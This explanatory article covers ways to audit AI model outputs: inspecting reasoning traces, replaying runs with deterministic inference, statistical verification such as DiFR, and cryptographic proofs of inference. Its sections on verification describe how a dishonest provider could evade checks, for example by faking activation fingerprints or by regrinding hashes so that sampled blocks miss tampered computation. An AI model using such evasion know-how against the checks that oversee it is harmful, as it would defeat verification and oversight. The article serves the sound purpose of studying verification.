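# Auditing AI Cognition: Inspection, Replay and Formal Verification

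## States, transitions, claims and the four ways to check them

Auditing the cognition of an AI system means checking how the system got from a question to an answer. An auditor may read the numbers inside the network, run the computation again, go through the written reasoning line by line, or test the final statement against a rule that settles whether it is true. These methods come from separate fields, including interpretability research, scientific computing and mathematical logic, and people use "verified" loosely for all of them. But they establish different things, and an answer can pass one of these checks and still be false.

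### From text to a sampled token

Most of these systems are large language models. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model that, after "So long and thanks for", assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the multipliers in that arithmetic, called weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model answers. The numbers the layers compute are called activations, and they change with every prompt. The model converts the last layer's vector into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a formula rescales the logits into probabilities. The program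 running the model then picks a token, commonly by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

How much of this an outsider can see depends on the developer. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model and record its activations. Outsiders use a closed-weight model through an app or a programming interface, so an outside auditor often has little more than the text.

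That text may include a reasoning trace, the intermediate work that a model writes before its answer. Developers encourage such work by training models on multi-step problems with clear right answers. Bowers and Ludäscher's *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures* reproduces a dialogue in which a user asks Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 131 is prime. In the trace, the model writes that none of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 divides 131, and that no larger prime needs testing because the square root of 131 is about 11.45. It concludes "yes". Like any other output, the trace consists of sampled tokens. The network's activations produce those tokens, but the tokens are not a record of the activations, so the network may have reached "yes" by some other route.

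### What there is to audit

A state is what a system holds at one moment. In a network, the state is the activations and the values cached from earlier tokens. In an argument, it is the list of things established so far. In *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), a system for checking informal arguments, the state is an ordered list of strings whose first entry starts as "ANSWER = ?". A transition is the change from one state to the next, such as one step of computation or reasoning. A claim is a statement the system puts forward as true, such as "131 is prime".

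States and transitions need separate checks because a correct transition can start from a wrong state. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how long language models can carry out a simple plan. They count a step as correct when the update from the previous state is right, even if the previous state was wrong. Someone who adds 340 to 58 and gets 398 has added correctly, even if the 58 was a mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, similarly point out that an item in an agent's memory can pass an integrity check, which confirms that it is intact, without being correct. To judge whether the item is correct, an auditor also has to consider its origin and its meaning.

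### Four kinds of check

In a plausibility check, a person or model judges whether an answer looks right, without a procedure that would settle whether it is right. Inspection means reading a state or record and testing what it represents. Replay means running the same computation again from recorded inputs and comparing the results. Formal verification means proving by fixed rules that an object meets a precisely written specification, often with a proof assistant, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them.

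| Check | Question it answers | What one must trust | What a pass means | What a fail means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Does the answer look right? | The judge's knowledge and attention | The judge found nothing wrong | The judge has a reason for doubt; the answer may still be right |
| Inspection | What does this state or record represent? | The record, the tool that reads it, and the reading of the tool's output | The evidence fits the proposed account | The account is wrong, or the tool missed something |
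| Replay | Does the same computation give the same result? | The recorded inputs and settings, and the machine used for the rerun | The recorded computation does yield the recorded result | The record, software, hardware or reported result differs somewhere |
| Formal verification | Does the object meet the specification? | The specification, the rules, and the program that applies them | The object meets the specification | This proof does not work; only a disproof shows that the object violates the specification |

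Replay closely resembles computational reproducibility, which the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines as obtaining consistent results from the same input data, steps, methods, code and conditions of analysis. For a language model, these must include the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the random numbers used to sample each token. Asking a chatbot the same question twice is not a replay, because the second answer is sampled with new random numbers.

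### One multiplication, checked four ways

Suppose a model answers that 17 × 24 = 398. Its trace gives 17 × 4 = 58 and 17 × 20 = 340, and adds the two.

Two quick checks give a hurried reader decent reasons to accept 398, but they can't distinguish it from the correct answer. The factors are fairly close to 20, so the product should be near 400, and 7 × 4 ends in 8, so the product should too. Many other wrong answers also pass both checks.

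An auditor can begin by inspecting the written record. Seven times four is 28, so the 8 is written down and the 2 is carried. One times four is 4, and adding the carried 2 makes 6, so the partial product is 68. The trace has 58, which a carry of 1 would give. With access to the activations, an auditor could look for that carry inside the network. In *The Shape of Addition* (2026), researchers trained probes, small programs that try to read a chosen quantity from the activations, on language models doing addition. Assuming that the model otherwise adds each column correctly, they traced an output digit that was one too low to an internal carry that was also one too low.

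A probe that decodes "carry 1" would fit the error, but it would not prove that the network carries. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, describes an apparent carry signal in a model's middle layers that was probably the tens digit of the output, because the two always went together in the test examples. Models also differ in whether they carry. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) documents an explicit carry in a small network trained on multiplication, and contrasts it with earlier studies in which large pretrained models relied on rules of thumb and showed no sign of carrying from right to left.

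An auditor can test more directly whether the wrong 58 caused the wrong total. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), researchers altered one partial product in a model's written multiplication and let the model continue. Here, the auditor could replace 58 with 78. A total of 418 would indicate that the model was following its written working. If the total were still 398, it probably came from somewhere else, such as direct recall.

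Replaying the run with the same weights, prompt, settings and random numbers gives 398 again, and under well-controlled conditions the logits may be bitwise identical (equal in every bit). This is good evidence that the log is accurate and that the model gave this answer to this prompt, but not that the arithmetic is correct. The National Academies give the same warning about scientific code. If the source code contains a mistake and a second researcher reruns it, the results will be consistent but still incorrect. The Academies add that sharing the code and data lets others look for the error. Replay helps an auditor in much the same way, because a fault is easier to investigate when it can be reproduced.

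The last check starts from the specification that the answer must equal the product of 17 and 24. By the distributive law, 17 × 24 = (17 × 20) + (17 × 4) = 340 + 68 = 408. Since 408 is not 398, the claim is false, even if it looked plausible and the model repeats it. A model with a stable fault will be wrong every time. The calculation needs no access to the model, but it doesn't show where the model went wrong. Inspection is used to find that.

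### Why plausibility weakens over long chains

Three lines of working are easy to check by eye, but a long argument is hard to check even when every step looks fine. If each of N steps is independently correct with probability p, all of them are correct with probability p^N. For fifty steps at 99% each, that is 0.99^50, or about 60%. Wang and colleagues note that the probability drops below one half at 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues rearrange the formula to show that the chance of an error-free run falls to s after roughly ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% therefore increases the length at which that chance is 50% from 69 steps to about 693.

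Independence is a strong assumption, because it means that an error at step 10 doesn't change the chance of an error at step 11. The formula also assumes constant accuracy and counts a run as failed after any error, even one that a later step repairs. Real systems can do better or worse than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues had models keep a running sum and planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, although models that reason before answering were largely unaffected.

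In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) found the opposite departure from independence. They ran 19 models on chains of 20 linked software tasks, and the models' pass rate was 33 percentage points higher than the product of their single-task pass rates would predict. Some of that gap may come from the benchmark's design, since successful runs often needed fewer than one call per nominal task. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than an empirically confirmed law. The 60% is likewise best read as a baseline for how fast confidence can fall.

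Errors can also go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found that the median fault began 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model annotated the runs, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

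Checking every step can stop errors from building up over a long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) split a Towers of Hanoi puzzle into more than a million single moves and sampled answers for each move until one answer led every other by k votes. If the right answer has probability p and there is only one wrong answer, the right one wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). At p = 0.99 and a lead of four votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves. Their system finished the puzzle without an error. But the method works only if the right answer is the most likely one at each step. If a model usually carries 1 from 28 instead of 2, voting would select the wrong answer, 398.

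### What "verified" is short for

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, and complete if it never rejects a true one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Wan and colleagues give the example of a grader that has neither property. It searches an answer for the string "48210", so it rejects the correct answer "48,210" and accepts a wrong answer that happens to contain those digits. Before using their own graders, they checked that each one failed a run in which the agent did nothing, passed the reference solution, and failed a run with corrupted evidence. A reviewer who then tried to fool the finished grader still found six ways to do it.

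Soundness and completeness presuppose a standard of correctness. In formal verification, that standard is the specification, the exact statement of what must hold. Engineers also define verification relative to requirements. The *verification* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, includes a definition from the ISO 9000 quality standard under which verification confirms, by objective evidence, that something fulfils specified requirements. The verdict can therefore change when the requirements change. For example, the answer 398 fails the specification "equals 17 × 24" but passes "lies within 5% of 17 × 24". A specification can also fail to express what its writer meant. Saldivar and Slivinski describe how a proof checker can flawlessly prove the wrong theorem, and give the example of an argument that starts by misreading "at most" as "at least", after which every step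 may be valid.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a verification result to be valid. In Bowers and Ludäscher's dialogue, it changes as the user asks for better and better evidence that 474,397,531 is prime. At first the user has only the model's claim. The user then gets a short program that tries every divisor up to about 21,781, and must trust the program and the machine that runs it.

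The model then supplies a certificate that the number, N, is prime. It consists of the prime factors of N − 1 and a number a such that a^(N−1) leaves remainder 1 on division by N, but a^((N−1)/p) does not for any prime factor p of N − 1. A sceptic can redo the arithmetic but has to accept the theorem that such a certificate implies primality. Finally, the model writes a proof of both the theorem and the primality of N for the proof assistant Lean. The sceptic still has to trust Lean's proof-checking core and the system it runs on, and that the formal statement means N is prime.

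Some trusted base always remains, so "verified" is always short for "verified against this specification, trusting this base". Wang and colleagues similarly recommend that verification claims state what was checked and where, separately from how confident anyone is. For the multiplication, the full claim would be that 398 fails the specification "equals 17 × 24", if we trust the rules of decimal arithmetic and whoever copied down the question.

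## Running a model's computation again

At a setting called temperature zero, the program running a language model always picks the token with the highest logit. There is no random draw, so the same prompt should give the same text every time, but in practice it often doesn't. An auditor who replays a logged answer therefore has to distinguish harmless numerical differences from signs of a wrong record or a wrong model.

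### How a rounding error becomes a different answer

Computers store a model's weights and activations in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact sum, 1253.4, needs five. Since the computer rounds after every addition, the total can depend on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post from an AI lab, gives an extreme example using 1e20, which is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 comes to 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 from the first sum, while 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) comes to 0.1. In another test in the post, adding the same eight numbers in 10,000 shuffled orders produced 102 different totals.

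When a model is generating text, the programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, called GPU kernels, rarely add results in an order that depends on which of the GPU's parallel cores finishes first. Many engineers had assumed that this was why the order varies. Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were bitwise identical.

The results of a model's computation depend on how much work arrives at once. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and GPU kernels divide the work differently for different batch sizes. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a row of four numbers to add. If the row is alone in the batch, two processors share it, and the total is (a + b) + (c + d). If the batch has four rows, each processor takes whole rows and adds a, b, c and d one after another. The last bits of the two totals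 can differ. The variation looks random to users because they can't see how busy the server is.

Such differences rarely matter unless two tokens have almost the same logit. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports one such near-tie in the open-weight model Qwen3-8B. At step 280 of an answer, one logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5 between runs, which reversed the ranking of two competing tokens. Those are adjacent values in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, so the change was as small as possible. The model then continued from a different token, and the answers diverged. The model was handling only one request, and the variation came from a software library for attention, the operation by which a network draws on earlier tokens. So batch size isn't the only cause, even if it is the main one, as Thinking Machines argues.

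*LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answers to 350 prompts run one at a time with its answers to the same prompts under normal batching. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and the next mismatch usually followed almost at once.

The effect can be large enough to distort evaluations. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that changing the number and type of GPUs and the batch size made a small reasoning model's accuracy vary by up to 9% and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens at temperature zero.

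### Fixing the order of the additions

A batch-invariant GPU kernel adds up each request's numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines sampled 1,000 completions of one prompt from the large open-weight model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero and got 80 distinct outputs. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 were identical, according to *The Unseen Variable*, a blog post about the experiment.

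The fix slows computation because it rules out the shortcuts that make GPUs fast. Gond and colleagues found that the batch-invariant version of one matrix multiplication ran 63% slower than the standard version. In SGLang, a popular program for running models, the deterministic mode cut throughput by 24% to 36%, depending on the workload. A request that needs a reproducible answer also slows the other requests in its batch. With eleven simultaneous requests, the server produced 931 tokens a second in normal mode, but only about 415 when one request needed a reproducible answer, because all eleven then had to use the slower GPU kernels.

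### A definition of deterministic inference

Servers vary other things besides the batch size. They may read a long prompt in chunks, reuse values cached from an earlier request that began the same way, or process several tokens in one pass instead of one at a time. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines determinism in a way that covers all of these variations.

The definition starts from a fixed configuration W: the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that affects the values. For each token, the server produces a record (ℓ, y), where ℓ is the exact bit pattern of the logits and y is the token. For a run T of the server and a request r, view(r, T) is the list of records that r received, in order. It leaves out other users' requests and any waiting time. The system is deterministic if the following holds for any two runs T₁ and T₂ under W and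 any new requests r₁ and r₂ in them:

If r₁.prompt = r₂.prompt and r₁.sampler₀ = r₂.sampler₀, then view(r₁, T₁) ≤ view(r₂, T₂) or view(r₂, T₂) ≤ view(r₁, T₁).

Here sampler₀ is the initial state of the sampler, including its source of random numbers, and ≤ means "is an opening part of". If one run has produced three tokens and the other five, the first three records must agree in every bit. The definition doesn't require the server to finish an answer, or even to start one.

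Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and of vLLM, another popular program, each with two versions of the attention code, FA3 and Triton. On the model Llama3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in all 784 comparisons. The fourth, SGLang with Triton, almost always gave different logits when it processed a finished answer in one pass than when it generated the answer token by token. On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations had mismatches in every category, as the table shows.

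| System, on Gemma3-4B | Different batches | Prompt in chunks | One pass against token by token | Reused cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default mode | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM batch-invariant, Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang deterministic, FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
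| SGLang deterministic, Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

The comparison of one pass with token-by-token generation matters most to an auditor, because the fast way to replay an answer is to read it all in one pass. On Gemma, three of the four deterministic combinations agreed in fewer than 2% of those cases. Qin and colleagues point out that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug, since a mode may be reliable for the narrower purpose its developers intended. But an auditor can infer little about other models or kinds of variation from a "deterministic" label on one.

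### What Vosti proves

Vosti is Qin and colleagues' own program for running models. It matched in all 5,488 comparisons, 784 for each of seven Llama and Gemma models. Tests cover only the cases someone tries, so the researchers also gave a two-layer proof that Vosti meets the definition.

One layer deals with the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache. This layer treats each GPU operation as a black box that always returns the same output for the same input. Verus, a tool for proving properties of Rust programs, then checks that a request's logits depend only on its own tokens so far. The central step shows that every cached value equals the value the model would compute from scratch for the same tokens. The rest of the proof is by induction, since two requests with the same prompt and sampler state get the same logits, so the sampler picks the same token for both and they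 enter the next step in the same state.

The other layer justifies treating each GPU kernel as a black box. An analyser compares how the kernel processes a request inside a batch with how it processes the same request alone, and proves that both runs perform the same operations in the same order on the same inputs. The analyser doesn't need to calculate how any sum rounds, because identical operations on identical inputs round identically.

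The proof still depends on a large trusted base, which includes the GPU, the compiler that turns source code into GPU instructions, the analyser, and the link between the two layers, since Verus takes the analyser's results as given. The proof also assumes that the values entering the attention calculation are finite, which Vosti doesn't check as it runs. The guarantee applies to one configuration on a single GPU, so a replay on different hardware may give different bits. Vosti generates tokens 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but it was slower than both programs' default modes in a test of full sessions.

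A deterministic engine can still produce wrong outputs. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that sets every logit to zero and always outputs token number zero, which satisfies the definition of determinism.

### Three cheaper ways to get the same bits

Researchers have also found ways to keep most of the fast GPU kernels. These methods work because most GPU kernels change the order of additions only when the shape of the batch changes. If the shape stays the same, a request gets the same result no matter which other requests are in the batch.

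LLM-42 generates tokens normally, then replays them in windows of fixed size. It releases the tokens that match and regenerates the rest from the first mismatch. Only requests that need reproducible answers incur this extra work. When one request in eleven needed them, throughput was within 3% of normal. When every request did, the system recomputed up to 11% of tokens, and on one of eight workloads it ran 6% slower than SGLang's deterministic mode. Larger windows make checking more efficient but waste more work after a mismatch. In one test, the share of tokens recomputed rose from about 7% with windows of 32 tokens to 46% with windows of 256.

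CoRun processes each prompt separately, then pads smaller batches with dummy entries to a fixed size, which was 256 in the tests. Zhao and colleagues timed one generation step for 32 requests at 19.4 milliseconds in normal mode, 88.4 with batch-invariant GPU kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. CoRun's overall throughput was 15% to 324% higher than with batch-invariant kernels. With few users, most of the batch is padding, and when only one request was active, CoRun was slower than the batch-invariant kernels once the padded size exceeded 64.

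BlockLock puts prompts of similar length into rows of fixed width and holds the number of rows constant. In paired runs with different neighbouring requests, Qi and colleagues found that ordinary batching gave the same answer 53% of the time and BlockLock gave it every time. BlockLock's main version took 5% to 7% longer than standard vLLM, while vLLM's batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long. BlockLock was about three times as fast as the researchers' imitation of CoRun in groups of four requests, but this comparison favours BlockLock because four requests leave a 256-place batch nearly empty. With prompts padded to 4,096 tokens, BlockLock was slightly slower than the imitation.

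The overheads are hard to rank because each team tested its design under conditions that suit it. LLM-42 seems best for a service that needs to reproduce only a few answers, and CoRun for large evaluations that keep the GPU full. BlockLock suits small groups of requests with similar lengths, but it doesn't guarantee the same results across batch sizes, so an auditor would have to record the number of rows in the batch and their width along with the prompt.

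### Replay without exact equality

None of these methods helps an auditor whose hardware or software differs from the provider's. That auditor needs a way to judge whether a difference in results is small enough to come from rounding. A larger difference may be a real error. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that kept the most likely tokens from being sampled and went unnoticed for weeks. The model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

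Their method, Token-DiFR, works even when the provider samples tokens at random. Many systems sample by adding a random number, called Gumbel noise, to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. The noise follows a distribution that makes this equivalent to a draw weighted by the model's probabilities. The check has five steps:

1. The provider and the verifier share a seed, a starting number from which both can generate the same noise g.
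2. The verifier runs the prompt and the provider's answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits ℓ at every position.
3. At each position, the verifier computes z(i) = ℓ(i) + T × g(i) for every token i, where T is the temperature, the setting that controls how random the sampling is. The token with the highest z is the verifier's own choice, v.
4. If the provider's token is c, the score is z(v) − z(c). It is zero when the two tokens are the same, and the verifier caps very large scores.
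5. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds a threshold. Runs on trusted machines, including any hardware the verifier considers acceptable, show beforehand how large the average can get through rounding alone.

Suppose T is 1 and the candidate tokens are "all", "the" and "your". The verifier's logits for them are 2.00, 1.70 and 0.50, and the noise values are −0.20, 0.15 and 0.60. The totals are 1.80, 1.85 and 1.10, so the verifier would pick "the". If the provider picked "all", the score is 0.05, which a small difference in rounding could explain. If the provider picked "your", the score is 0.75, which rounding is less likely to explain.

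Suppose that 98 of 100 tokens match and the other two each score 0.05. The average is 0.001, which passes if the threshold is 0.01. If five tokens each scored 0.75 and the rest matched, the average would be 0.0375, and the verifier would flag the provider. In Karvonen and colleagues' data for Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 0.00 to two decimals for honest runs, 0.04 for a model with weights compressed to 4 bits, and 0.51 for a run with the wrong seed.

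They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a faulty batch of tokens gets a higher score than an honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect detection. The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models.

| Fault | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.71 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
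| Cache compressed to 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The check needs many tokens because a slightly faulty system still picks the right token most of the time. With 300 tokens, the AUC for 4-bit weights was above 0.999. When the researchers allowed at most 1% false alarms, the AUC was 0.977, and a verifier needed about 1,000 tokens for near-certainty. The temperature fault was hard to detect here because the honest runs came from two types of GPU, and the differences between them hid the fault. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

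A high score shows that the provider's setup differs from the verifier's, but not that the provider is cheating. Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services running Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, where no seed is necessary. Two of the services with high scores used an older template for formatting the conversation, which probably explained much of the difference. A dishonest provider could also evade such spot checks by running the proper model only for requests at temperature zero.

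### What an activation fingerprint establishes

Comparing activations reveals a fault much sooner than comparing tokens, because activations differ slightly even when the chosen token is the same. In Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, the provider multiplies the activations at a position by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, a fingerprint, and sends it with the answer. The verifier runs the text through the model, computes a fingerprint with the same matrix and measures the distance between the two. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999. The provider and verifier don't need to share a sampling seed.

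A matching fingerprint shows that the model produces those activations when it reads the text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write an answer by hand, run it through the correct model, record the fingerprints and pass with a perfect score. Karvonen and colleagues therefore call such fingerprints proof of "reconstructability" rather than of genuine generation. Their tests support this, since Activation-DiFR did no better than chance at detecting a wrong sampling seed when false alarms were held to 1%.

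Fingerprints are still useful against a provider that wants to save money with a cheaper model, because making valid ones requires running the correct model anyway. To catch a provider that alters the text, the verifier has to check the sampling too, for example with Token-DiFR. Both checks require the weights, so an outsider verifying a closed-weight model would need a cryptographic proof from the provider instead.

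### Replaying an agent

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as web search, databases and file systems, so replaying it also requires a record of what those tools returned. Programmers have long replayed ordinary software this way. *Good to Go* (2026) cites rr, a debugger that records a program's execution and plays it back, and web tests that reuse saved server responses.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways to repeat an agent's run. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different outcome may come from the agent or from a change in the world, such as a new share price. In a controlled replay, the agent gets recorded or simulated responses instead. The record must include the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the stopping rule and the state of the environment, including any files the agent could read. If the agent asked for the time,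 the replay must return the recorded time.

If the model's output changes slightly during a replay and the agent makes a call that has no saved response, the replay needs a rule for what happens next, such as stopping and reporting the mismatch. Someone also has to reset the environment between attempts. Otherwise, a file the agent deleted in the first run will be missing in the second.

Suppose an agent looks up a share price, gets 41.20 and places an order. A controlled replay can confirm that the agent places the same order when the price is 41.20. But the replay reads the price from the record, so it can't show that the price was right or that nobody has edited the record since.

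Detailed records also create a privacy problem. *Chronicle* (2026), a replay tool for testing agents, copies prompts, the agent's state and the inputs to its tools, any of which may contain passwords or personal data. It removes sensitive values before saving anything, but keeps the structure that the tests rely on. That works for testing software, but an auditor needs the original text to replay the model exactly, because removing a name or password changes the input and will generally change the logits.

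## Cryptographic proofs that a stated model produced an answer

Customers of a closed-weight model can't replay an answer because they don't have the weights, and they can't see the provider's hidden prompts or the model's hidden reasoning. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could exploit this to save money. It could send requests to a smaller model, compress the weights, drop part of a long prompt, cut the reasoning short or return a cached answer to a similar question. If it did so for only a small share of requests, customers couldn't tell from the text. Someone other than the provider may also be responsible. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly substitute another model to cut costs, and attackers who tamper with the tokens.

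### Commitments, proofs and attested hardware

A commitment is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To commit to a large file, a provider can build a Merkle tree. The provider splits the file into pieces and computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the piece changes, then hashes those hashes in groups until a single hash, the root, remains. To show later that a piece belongs to the file, the provider reveals the piece and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, and anyone can recompute the root. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) defines the property that makes this useful, position-binding, which means that nobody can feasibly open the same position to two different values. The customer has to trust the hash function. But a commitment only fixes a set of weights, and the provider may have used others to write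 the reply.

A zero-knowledge proof can connect an answer to the stated model. Such a proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is roughly "I know weights that match this public commitment, and running them on this prompt gives this reply". The customer can check the proof without the weights, but has to trust some cryptographic assumptions, the design of the proof system and the program that checks the proof.

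Hardware attestation relies on a chip instead. As a server starts, the chip records a hash of the software and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a research design in which only servers that pass this kind of check can read users' data. Attestation adds little overhead. Song cites measurements on an H100, a data-centre GPU, in which it reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But the customer has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, NVIDIA excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its guarantee for the H100. This weakens attestation as a check on the provider, who may have physical access to the machine.

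### Why full proofs are expensive

Most proof systems work with equations between whole numbers modulo a prime, so the prover turns each multiplication, rounding step and table lookup into such equations and commits to the intermediate values. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) counts about 600 billion committed values and 700 billion lookups for one sequence of 16,384 tokens in Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters.

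Modular arithmetic can also let a wrong sum pass the check. Modulo 7, 3 + 5 equals 1, so a checker that worked only modulo 7 would accept 1 as the sum. Sable uses a prime of about 2 billion, and some sums inside a large model reach a quarter or half of that, so the proof has to show that the numbers in every equation stay small enough to rule out this error.

Floating-point rounding is another obstacle because it depends on the order of operations. Most full proofs avoid the problem by replacing the model with an integer version in which every rounding step has one correct result. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the usual 16-bit model ranked the same token first at 86.3% of positions in a test text. The integer version scored 81.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 83.2% for the 16-bit model. The proof covers only the integer version, so a provider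 that uses Sable has to serve that version to customers.

Early systems were slow even on small models. Song cites ZKML, a 2024 system that took 3,652 seconds to prove one run of an 81-million-parameter GPT-2 on 128 virtual processors. zkLLM, from the same year, took 803 seconds for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for zkLLM on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. A 2025 preprint that noze cites gives 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B on a single processor core, or more than 41 hours for a thousand tokens. Proofs on ordinary processors remain slow. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a run on 16 tokens took 104 seconds for GPT-2 Small and 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large.

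Recent GPU systems are much faster:

| System | Model | Length of text | Tokens per second on one GPU | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 44 | 135 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | about 111 | 18.8 MB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | about 16,000 tokens | 53 | 4 to 8 MiB |

The systems differ in what they prove. Sable covers every token of the reply, the random sampling and the stopping rule. Generating a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, so it suits audits of open-weight models.

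FlashProve, from Anthropic, hides the weights. Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which helps explain the speed. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof checks one token by default and can also check the whole reply less strictly. It doesn't check random sampling, and a reply that has been cut short still passes. According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary pass over the same text.

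The start-up Attestable announced its system in August 2026. noze points out that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let outsiders repeat the benchmarks.

### Proving only part of a run

A provider can save work by committing to the whole run and proving only the parts that a verifier picks. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to all the activations in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals the values along one path through the network. Checking them takes 12.4 milliseconds. The provider also has to reveal the weights along the path, which is a drawback if the weights are meant to stay private.

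TensorCommitments adds 0.97% to the provider's running time on Llama 2. The verifier ranks the layers by their likely influence on the output and checks the highest-ranked ones. The protection is statistical because it depends on which layers the verifier picks. The method also assumes a published model and a trusted party who sets up the system and keeps its secret values hidden.

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) proved 5 of the 163 blocks of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model in 1,259 seconds. Their method needs a source of randomness outside the provider's control to choose the blocks. If the choice follows from a hash of the provider's own commitment, a dishonest provider can change an irrelevant detail and rehash until the choice misses the bad blocks. Song reports that this attack took 12.5 milliseconds. The method also proves an integer version of the model and doesn't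 hide the weights.

### How FlashProve-Next checks a reply

FlashProve-Next is an independent researcher's project, separate from Anthropic's FlashProve. Song designed it to prove samples of the floating-point run itself, without revealing the weights or hidden text. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, sampling rule and rounding tolerances. A one-time proof shows that the commitment is well formed.
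2. The model answers the request in the normal way, while added code records the inputs and outputs of each matrix multiplication and attention step. The provider then commits to this record.
3. A hash of the commitment and the full visible reply determines which blocks of computation and which token choices to check. More expensive blocks are more likely to come up.
4. For each sampled block, the proof takes the recorded inputs and the committed weights, computes a reference result and shows that the recorded output is close enough to it. For each sampled token, it shows that the sampling rule could have picked that token, given the rounding.
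5. The customer checks the proof against the published commitment, the request and the reply.

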